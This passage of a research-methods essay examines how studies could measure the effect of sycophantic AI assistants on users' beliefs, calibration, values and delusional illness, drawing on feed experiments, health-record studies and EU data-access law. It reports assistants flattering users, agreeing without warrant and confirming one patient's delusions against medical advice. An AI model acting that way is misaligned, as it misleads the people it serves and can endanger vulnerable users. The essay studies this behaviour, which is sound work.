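The design also excludes people who would refuse $40 a week to give up ChatGPT. They may rely on it more than the participants do, and may be more influenced by it.

### Changing the answers on the way to the screen

Outside researchers can also vary how much an assistant agrees with users, by changing its answers after the developer has sent them. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* describes a similar method, which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used on X without needing the company's permission. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feed.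 The experiment involved 1,256 people over ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Those who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the opposing party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more of it felt colder by about as much.

An extension can replace text as well as reorder it. The tool in *Outer Limits* (2026) replaces the title, body and comments of a Reddit post with the researchers' own text, and only the participant sees the change. *GPTFootprint* (2025) describes an extension that ran on top of ChatGPT for a week, though it displayed information about environmental impact and did not change the answers.

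Combining these methods would test the effect of an assistant's agreement in ordinary use. When Marta asks about her supplement, the extension intercepts the answer and sends it to a second model. In one group, that model removes unwarranted agreement and adds any important point the answer left out. In the other, it makes the same number of unimportant changes, so that both groups wait equally long and get similarly polished prose. The researchers survey both groups before and after the experiment.

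Unlike a feed, a conversation depends on what came before, and ChatGPT still has its original answer on record. If the rewritten answer tells Marta that most coughs clear up by themselves and she asks, "How do you know that?", ChatGPT will have no record of the claim she is asking about. The extension could change her message too, but the conversation would soon become a mix of original and altered messages.

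Researchers could build their own chat page, connect it to a commercial model, and give each group a different system prompt. The conversation would then be consistent, and the page would work on a phone. But participants would lose the memory and habits they have built up with their usual assistant, and the assistant would differ slightly from the one the developer deploys.

Browser extensions don't work in apps. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* reports that Piccardi's team, whose extension has this limit, has made the code freely available and is exploring an app version. *GPTFootprint* asked participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for the week. Many people are also unwilling to run such a program on their computer. When Gauthier and colleagues offered $2 to run one that recorded X feeds, 784 of the 6,043 people who had completed the first survey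 did so.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a proposal for measuring chatbots' influence on belief, uses a separate interface. It compares how people's views change after talking to a chatbot with how they changed in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens learn about an issue and discuss it with each other. If the chatbot moves people in the same direction as informed discussion, there is reason to think its influence is benign. This gives researchers a standard for questions with no correct answer. The proposal includes a preregistered randomised experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance.

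Its control group is also important because six of its twelve topics concern how people and chatbots should interact, and just talking to a chatbot might change someone's mind about those. But the researchers choose the topics, so the method doesn't show what happens when people bring their own. Using the method in one of the four designs above would fill that gap for public questions, but not for private ones like Marta's quarrel with her brother.

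### Assigning whole towns

Spillover can distort the results of all these designs. Assigning whole towns, schools or groups of friends together reduces the problem, because most of the people someone talks to are then in the same study group.

A developer could also measure the spillover by randomly choosing half of a set of towns and giving a less agreeable assistant to a random half of the users in the chosen towns. In an invented example, average confidence in a false claim ends up at 60 per cent in the untouched towns. In the chosen towns, it ends up at 54 per cent among users with the new version and 58 per cent among users who kept the old one. Comparing the two groups within the chosen towns gives an effect of 4 points. Comparing each group with the untouched towns shows that the new version lowered its users' confidence by 6 points and their neighbours' by 2.

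Randomising by town requires a much larger study than randomising individuals, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If m people answer in each town and the correlation between answers within a town is ρ, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.05 between two sets of towns would take about 69 towns and 69,000 people in each set.

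Only a developer could randomise by town. Outside researchers could work with schools or employers that provide an assistant to everyone, and vary its standing instructions from one class or office to the next. Neither design captures influence that spreads online, where Marta's comments may reach people anywhere. Households and friendship groups are cheaper to study because they are small, but they miss even more of this influence.

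### What carries over to private conversations

| Study | What the researchers varied | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed on X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD when switched on, none detected when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues, as reported by Beckwith | Hostile political posts on X | 1,256 | 10 days | Just over 2 points out of 100 |
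| Chmel and colleagues | Incentives to follow video creators | 4,716 | 5 months | About 0.1 SD |
| Lee and colleagues | AI answers above search results | 37,561 | 38 days | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI assistants | 625 | 2 weeks | Not measured |

These studies show that researchers can change what people see for weeks, keep most of them in the study, and detect effects of around 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 1,600 people per group if participants were not surveyed beforehand. It is less clear whether assistants would have effects that large.

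One reason to expect smaller average effects is that most use of assistants has little to do with contested beliefs. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. By contrast, about half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political in the data that Gauthier and colleagues collected. A study of assistants could make up for this by asking people at the start what they are wondering about, and tracking their beliefs about those questions. It shouldn't pick the beliefs from later conversations, because the version of the assistant may have affected what people chose to discuss.

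On the other hand, an assistant responds to the individual in a way that a feed doesn't. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, and the people whose views shifted seem to have been mainly Republicans and independents. An agreeable assistant can tailor its arguments to each user, including those a fixed slant wouldn't persuade.

The kind of belief also matters. Switching X's algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side, but opinions about recent events, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, were easier to change. Many of the questions people ask an assistant are similarly new to them. Marta had no settled view of the supplement a month ago, so her belief about it may be more like an opinion about recent news than a long-held party loyalty.

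### Consent and people at risk

Developers often test new versions on their users, generally without asking each of them. Researchers who ask users what they believe, and link the answers to their conversations, need their consent. But if the researchers explain that they are testing whether flattery makes people overconfident, participants will watch for flattery, and the study will no longer measure ordinary use.

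A reasonable compromise is to tell people that they may get different versions of the assistant, that researchers will study how this affects their opinions, and that they will learn the details at the end. They should be able to leave at any time and to withdraw their data after learning the details. The extension in *Social-Annotate* (2026) supports either approach, with a "blind" mode that hides its changes to a page and an "aware" mode for studies that need to signal them. Hiding a change to medical advice is riskier than hiding a change to a Reddit post, so an extension that rewrites an assistant's answers should never remove a warning.

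The choice of treatment matters too. Gauthier and colleagues assigned people only to feeds that any user of X could already choose. Piccardi's team did make some feeds more hostile, but according to Scientific American they moved hostile posts up only slightly, while moving them down a lot. Researchers studying assistants could similarly limit the treatment by comparing the default only with a less agreeable version, so that nobody gets a more sycophantic assistant than the one they already have. This comparison would still measure the effect that matters to a developer.

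Even then, a large study will include people in trouble. If 12,600 people each have 50 conversations, the total is 630,000. In Claude's logs, 0.076 per cent of conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. At that rate, the study would include about 480 such conversations. The researchers wouldn't have caused most of them, but they would be responsible for knowing about them. They would need a way to spot people in danger, someone qualified to respond, and an independent board with the power to stop the study.

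Excluding anyone with a history of psychosis would reduce the risk, but it would leave out the people for whom the question is most urgent. Less agreement isn't automatically safe for them either, since a person in crisis may take contradiction badly. Asking participants to stop using an assistant also carries risks, because some people rely on one for medical information or company. Researchers could let them keep it for emergencies, though this would slightly weaken the comparison.

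### Who controls the study?

The design with the best data also depends most on the developer. The developer would choose the versions, assign the users and hold the records, and it has a stake in the result. Even honest outside researchers would have to take some things on trust. Lee and colleagues, for example, had to rely on the Washington Post's statement that it had assigned readers without regard to who they were.

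Running a study without the company's help also has drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X this way, note that their sample was smaller as a result and that they could check which feed most participants had used only by asking them. A company can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. This risk is even greater with assistants because developers replace their models so often.

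A developer and an outside research team could divide the work. The developer would randomly assign users to versions of the assistant and deliver those versions, while the outside team would write the survey, publish its plan in advance and collect the answers. The developer would never see individual answers, and the team would learn who was in which group only after the last survey. A contract would let the team publish whatever it found.

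OpenAI has already done part of this. *Investigating affective use and emotional well being on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed over 4,000 users in addition to running the four-week trial. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's team analysed the conversations automatically, to protect privacy, and connected users' answers to features of their conversations. The MIT team ran the trial, with ethics board approval and a preregistered plan. So OpenAI can survey its users and connect the answers to what they do in ChatGPT, but this survey asked how they felt about ChatGPT, not whether they had come to believe something false.

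No developer appears to have promised to do more. OpenAI's commitments after the GPT‑4o update concerned how it trains and tests the assistant, not what its users come to believe.

### What European law adds

Researchers in the European Union will soon have some right to data that OpenAI hasn't volunteered. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with it. ChatGPT is the only assistant in that decision.

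*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two kinds of data access that Article 40 of the Act gives researchers. The first covers data publicly visible on the service and has applied since 2023. The second lets researchers who meet stricter conditions apply through national regulators for data that isn't public, and came fully into effect only in October 2025. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as effects on elections or mental well-being.

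The right to public data won't help much here, because conversations with ChatGPT are private. Access to non-public data depends on whether the Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine also covers its chat function, which nobody has settled yet. Many conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there. They think there is a case that the chat function counts as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess.

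Enforcement may also be slow. The Commission fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, 17 months after publishing its preliminary findings. The decision dealt partly with researchers' access to public data.

Even the broadest reading of Article 40 gives researchers access to records, but not the power to make OpenAI run an experiment. But OpenAI's A/B tests are already experiments, and its records presumably show which users got which version. Researchers could survey several thousand consenting users at regular intervals and ask OpenAI, under Article 40, which test groups those people had been in. OpenAI would already have assigned the groups at random. It is unknown whether a regulator would approve such a request, and the method would work only for tests that lasted long enough and included enough of the people surveyed. If a test covered 1 per cent of users, a panel of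 5,000 would include about 50 of them, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but not one near 0.05.

Users can also supply some of the data. At the end of their study, Zhao and colleagues asked participants to share records of how much they used ChatGPT, and 326 of the 442 who answered the follow-up survey agreed. People who share their records may differ from those who don't, but researchers can ask users for these records in any country, without waiting for a regulator or a developer.

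## Which outcomes can be measured well, and which cannot?

Effects on the accuracy and calibration of people's beliefs are the easiest to measure, if the questions have known answers. Clinical delusion is too rare for an ordinary trial to detect, and nobody has a good test of whether a person's values are still their own. The table ranks nine outcomes by how much a study could establish about them with present methods.

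| Rank | Outcome | Instrument | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy on checkable questions | Quiz with known answers | Minutes, plus a repeat weeks later | Leaves out quarrels and most other private matters |
| 2 | Confidence and calibration | Percentage ratings on many questions, scored against the truth | Minutes, plus a repeat weeks later | Takes dozens of questions per person |
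| 3 | Attitude extremity | Several rating scales, before and after | Minutes to months | A more extreme view may be a better one |
| 4 | Observed behaviour | Choices with real stakes, purchases, results on a task | Days to months | Behaviour can change without belief |
| 5 | Trust in other sources | Where people turn with a new question | Weeks to months | Answers depend heavily on wording |
| 6 | Stated intentions | Rating of how likely someone is to act | Minutes | Many people don't follow through |
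| 7 | Variety of belief across a population | Repeated population surveys | Years | No control group |
| 8 | Clinical delusion | Clinician's diagnosis, health records | Years | Too rare for trials, and records miss cases |
| 9 | Authenticity of values | Later regret or endorsement | Months to years | No agreed standard |

### Scoring confidence against the truth

Suppose Marta is 60 per cent sure that the supplement cured her cough, and an agreeable assistant raises her confidence to 90 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between her confidence and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

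| | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| The claim is true | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.1² = 0.01 |

The supplement did nothing, so her score worsened, more than doubling. If it had worked, the same conversation would have improved her score from 0.16 to 0.01. A researcher who recorded only the 30-point rise in confidence couldn't tell whether the assistant had harmed or helped her.

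Now suppose she makes the same jump on 20 different claims. If t is the share of them that are true, her average score changes by

0.45(1 − t) − 0.15t = 0.45 − 0.6t,

which is zero when t is 0.75. If 12 of the 20 claims are true, her score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33. If 18 are true, it improves from 0.18 to 0.09. So the extra confidence does harm only if fewer than three quarters of the claims are true.

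The Brier score also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If Marta thinks a claim has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. If researchers instead used the plain distance between confidence and truth, anyone more than 50 per cent sure would do best by claiming to be certain.

A good Brier score requires knowledge as well as calibration. On a quiz where half the claims are true, someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, even if she knows nothing about the claims. To measure calibration separately, researchers can check what percentage of the answers given at around 80 per cent confidence were right. With 20 such answers from one person, chance would typically shift that percentage by nine points, so researchers need to ask each person many questions or pool many people's answers.

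The experiment on novices repairing programs shows why confidence is worth recording. Bo and colleagues gave students 12 statements about each program, half of them true, and asked them to rate each on a slider from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on how many statements students got right, but it significantly lowered a second score, which averaged how far they had moved the slider in the correct direction. A student whose rating of a true statement drops from 70 to 10 still counts as right, even though she has lost most of her justified confidence.

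That second score has the same flaw as the plain distance, since a student who was 60 per cent sure would maximise their expected score by moving the slider to 100. This probably did no harm here because the students earned a flat fee. A study that pays people for accuracy should use the Brier score and state its scale, because some versions, including the one in Bo and colleagues' screening quiz, run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

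### Opinions, plans and actions

Many questions people discuss with assistants have no established correct answer. Researchers can still measure how extreme someone's attitude is, but they can't count a move from +1 to +3 on an attitude scale as an error. For example, someone might come to favour a new bus lane more strongly because the assistant flattered them or because it gave them a good argument.

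Actions are less ambiguous than opinions, and they don't always match what people say. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, for example, satisfaction with social life fell but time spent with other people didn't. Intentions are easy to record, but someone who intends to apologise to their brother may never do it.

Researchers could instead offer Marta a real choice, such as between a voucher for more of the supplement and one of equal value for the pharmacy. Her choice would only be indirect evidence of what she believes, because she might pick the supplement out of habit. Researchers can also measure results on a task. The students' programs gained on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 per cent with the agreeable one, a gap that politeness towards the researchers can't have produced.

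Trust in other sources is harder to measure than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, and then asked every week about the chatbot they had been using. These are different questions, because someone may be reluctant to consult chatbots in general but willing to consult the one they use. The researchers therefore didn't adjust their main analysis for the first answer, though adjusting for it led to the same conclusion. A more direct test would give people a new problem halfway through the study and record whom they consulted.

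### What goes wrong in a survey

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes a way to bound this bias. Researchers hint to some participants that they hope for high answers and to others that they hope for low ones. The answer people would give without any pressure should lie between the two. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The paper describes this as modest, but a study of assistants may be trying to detect an effect of 0.05.

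Pressure that affects both groups equally cancels out when researchers compare them. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand effects in survey experiments* by repeating five types of political experiment with more than 12,000 people. Telling a random subset what the researchers expected to find did not change the results, and even paying people to confirm the expectation did not change them consistently. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with such pressure.

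People in a trial of assistants spend weeks with the treatment, so they have more chance to guess the study's purpose than people taking a short survey. If one group's assistant praises everything they write, that group may guess the purpose while the other doesn't. Researchers can hide the key questions among unrelated ones and ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. If they still have doubts, they can add groups that receive hints about the purpose.

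The first survey can also change the answers to the second. Asking Marta how sure she is about the supplement may prompt her to think about it, or to ask the assistant. Researchers can measure this influence with a Solomon four-group design, in which only half of each treatment group takes the first survey. If the agreeable assistant raises confidence by 6 points among people who took the first survey and by 3 among those who didn't, the survey has doubled the apparent effect. But studies of sycophancy need a first survey to know which way each person was leaning. A good compromise is to ask everyone several weeks in advance, as part of a long questionnaire on other subjects.

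Surveying some groups more often than others causes a similar problem. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a chatbot answered questions after every session and every week, while people without one answered only at the start and the end. The extra questions could explain part of any difference between those groups. The comparison between the agreeable and neutral chatbots doesn't have this problem.

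Regression to the mean, which may have distorted the study of political comments on Reddit, can also distort any study that recruits people for their extreme views. If two surveys a month apart correlate at 0.7, people who scored two standard deviations above average on the first will average only 1.4 above on the second, so an assistant with no effect would seem to have moderated them. Researchers can correct for this by randomly assigning the recruits to different assistants, since both groups will then drift back by the same amount. If they also want to describe how each group changed, they can select people with one survey and use a second as the baseline.

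Single questions are noisy. Someone who answers 4 out of 7 today might answer 5 tomorrow without having changed her mind. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and a measured effect shrinks by its square root. With a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.05 shows up as 0.035, and the study needs twice as many people as it would with a perfect measure. Averaging k questions that are equally reliable, with reliability r, raises the figure to

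kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so four questions with a reliability of 0.5 give 0.8 together. The study then needs only 25 per cent more people than with a perfect measure.

Some noise comes from people who don't read the questions. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 young Americans online and removed 44 for failing at least one of two attention checks. In a trial, such checks should come before random assignment. If they come later, one assistant may make people more careless than the other does, and removing those people would leave groups that are no longer comparable.

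Measuring many outcomes also increases the risk of false positives. If a study tests nine unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the assistant affects none of them, there is still a 37 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. Researchers can choose a main outcome in advance or correct for the number of tests. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which compared an objective chatbot, a default one and two with different degrees of sycophancy, corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the difference in how the four chatbots changed opinions was still significant (p = 0.016), but the result for loss of confidence narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.056).

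A survey can miss a real effect if it is done too late or too early. If a conversation raises someone's confidence in a belief by 4 points and the effect halves every week, only a quarter of a point will remain after four weeks. Researchers could randomly assign people to answer after a day, a week or a month, which would show how quickly the effect fades without questioning anyone repeatedly. Other effects may take time to appear. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift towards strange convictions over days or weeks, and argues for tracking the whole change.

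### Whose values are they?

Better surveys won't help much with measuring the authenticity of values, because researchers don't know what a correct answer would look like. In their study of Claude's logs, Sharma and colleagues define values as the deeper principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations, and they think each person has to discover their own. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about the facts by describing the forest as scrubland. It could also talk her into putting economic needs first when she knows the facts and has always cared more about nature.

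The second case is very hard to tell from an honest change of mind, and the transcript may look the same for both. People revise their priorities after talking to friends or reading novels, and we don't usually think this makes their values less their own.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had made judgements against their own values, and found none in about 1.5 million conversations. They did find signs that users had *acted* against their values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600, because some users came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The difference may reflect what people report more than what happens to them. People can easily notice that they regret a message, but someone whose values have shifted will judge the shift by their new values and probably approve of it.

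One partial test is to wait some months, tell people exactly how the assistant was set up to treat them, and ask whether they still stand by their decisions. If people who had the agreeable assistant stand by their decisions less often than people who had the neutral one, that would be a reason for concern. But regret also depends on luck. A person who left a job on the assistant's advice will regret it more if the next employer goes bankrupt.

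### Why averages don't settle rare harms

Clinicians broadly agree on what counts as a delusion, but the average across users may change only slightly even when many people are seriously harmed.

Suppose researchers score people on how prone they are to delusional beliefs, the scores follow a bell curve, and anyone more than three standard deviations above the average is in serious trouble. That is 0.135 per cent of people, or about 1.62 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If the assistant raises everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the cutoff is only 2.95 standard deviations above the new average. About 0.159 per cent of people are now beyond it, and the increase is

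1.2 billion × (0.00159 − 0.00135) ≈ 290,000 people.

A trial with 6,300 people in each group would probably detect the average shift. But about 10 people in one group and 8 or 9 in the other would fall beyond the cutoff, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The figure of 290,000 illustrates the problem but shouldn't be used as an estimate, because real scores don't follow a bell curve. Buck and Maheux used a questionnaire on early signs of psychosis whose total can't go below zero. Among people who had used AI, the average score was 13.9 and the standard deviation was 17.1. A bell curve with those figures would put about a fifth of people below zero. Most people must have had low scores while a minority had very high ones, and we can't work out the size of that minority from the average and standard deviation. A high score also isn't a diagnosis. Some 28 per cent of the sample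 reached the threshold for elevated risk, far more than will ever develop psychosis.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If one user in 100 moved by five standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average shift would still be 0.05, but nearly 12 million more people would be beyond the cutoff. If only people near the middle moved, the number beyond the cutoff might not rise. If agreement pushed people in opposite directions, the average might not change, but if the spread of scores widened by 2 per cent, about 340,000 more people would be beyond the cutoff.

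### Starting from the cases

Since a trial would contain too few cases, researchers can start with people who are already ill, for example by searching health records. The most detailed attempt so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which studied patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It compared the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened with two other groups of psychotic patients. One group was 17 people whose notes mentioned harmless uses of AI, such as looking up recipes, and the other was 28 people who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

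Of the patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed, 61 per cent were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18 per cent of those whose use was harmless and 29 per cent of those with delusions about AI. People may be most vulnerable early in the illness, or doctors may ask more about recent habits when they first meet a patient. Because all 73 patients' notes mentioned AI, the study can't show whether people with psychosis had used chatbots more than anyone else.

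Trends in health records are hard to interpret. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT‑4o in May 2024, a period that makes up only 57 per cent of the time studied. But by then many more people were using chatbots, and doctors had heard more about the problem. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the similar Danish study, told Healthcare in Europe that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in the Danish records. His team searched for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*, so it would probably have missed a note saying that a patient "talks to his computer all night".

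Different ways of finding cases identify different groups of people. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half from the users themselves and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Only 32 per cent reported a previous mental illness, whereas 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had previously received outpatient treatment. Neither figure can be used to estimate the risk for someone with or without a psychiatric history, because hospitals see people who seek treatment and surveys attract people who want to tell their story. The accounts are more useful for deciding what to ask. The most common delusion was that the AI was conscious, which older questionnaires are unlikely to mention.

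Researchers also need to agree on what counts as a case. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that most reported cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thinking, so some clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis". A hospital that counted only full psychosis would report a lower rate than one that counted any delusion, even if their patients were identical.

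Individual case reports can't establish whether a chatbot made someone ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The report includes excerpts from the chats, which is rare and valuable. But the man's mania was substance-induced, and he might have become just as ill without the chatbot.

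A case-control study would provide better evidence. Researchers would take, say, 500 people with a first delusional illness and 1,500 people without one, matched for age, district and month, and ask both groups the same questions about their earlier use of assistants. In an invented example, 75 of the 500 patients (15 per cent) and 120 of the 1,500 others (8 per cent) had used an agreeable assistant every day. The odds ratio is

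(75/425) / (120/1,380) ≈ 2.

When an illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so daily users were about twice as likely to fall ill. If one person in 4,000 develops such an illness each year, researchers would have to follow two million people for a year to find the same 500 patients.

The ratio still doesn't show that the assistant caused the illness. Buck and Maheux found that people at elevated risk of psychosis had 2.6 times the odds of using AI several times a day, but they surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the risk or the heavy use came first. Early symptoms, such as sleeping badly and starting to feel watched, may lead someone to use ChatGPT more. A case-control study can reduce this problem by counting only use from before the first symptoms, preferably from chat logs, since people who are ill may remember their use differently.

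It would be better still to compare people who had different versions of the assistant, if the developer had assigned versions at random, because illness couldn't then affect which version someone got. If two million people used each version for a year and agreed to have their health records linked to the study, researchers would probably detect a 20 per cent increase in cases (600 instead of 500). That would be an enormous undertaking. As a much cheaper first step, Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI use.

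### Beliefs across a whole population

Some effects on groups wouldn't appear even in a perfect record of every individual. Suppose 101 villagers vote on whether their well is safe. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which is right 75 per cent of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each villager is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 75 per cent of the time.

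A trial that randomised individuals would measure the gain of 15 percentage points but not the loss. To detect the loss, researchers would have to ask many questions and check whether people were wrong about the same ones. The true loss would be smaller, because real villagers already share newspapers and gossip, so their mistakes were never independent. An assistant that agreed with each villager would leave their disagreements in place. Approval training might therefore preserve variety while making individuals less accurate, and a more truthful assistant might improve their accuracy but reduce variety.

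Researchers can put a number on variety by asking people an open question, such as why food prices have risen, and sorting the answers into types. If the shares of people giving each type are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of explanations is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

If six explanations are equally popular, the effective number of explanations is 6. If half the population settles on one and the other five get 10 per cent each, the effective number falls to 3.3, even though people still hold all six. An average on a rating scale could miss this change.

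Asking a new random sample the same question every year would show whether people's answers were becoming less varied, without one survey influencing the next. It wouldn't show why, since television or a new government could have the same effect. Researchers could investigate the cause by also asking the leading assistants each question. If people's answers became less varied mainly on questions where the assistants all agreed, and stayed as varied where the assistants differed, assistants would become a more likely explanation.

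With 2,000 people a year, such a survey would probably detect a rise in the most popular explanation's share from 30 to 34 per cent. It would be much worse at showing whether unusual beliefs were disappearing, because a belief held by one person in 1,000 would appear only about twice in each sample.
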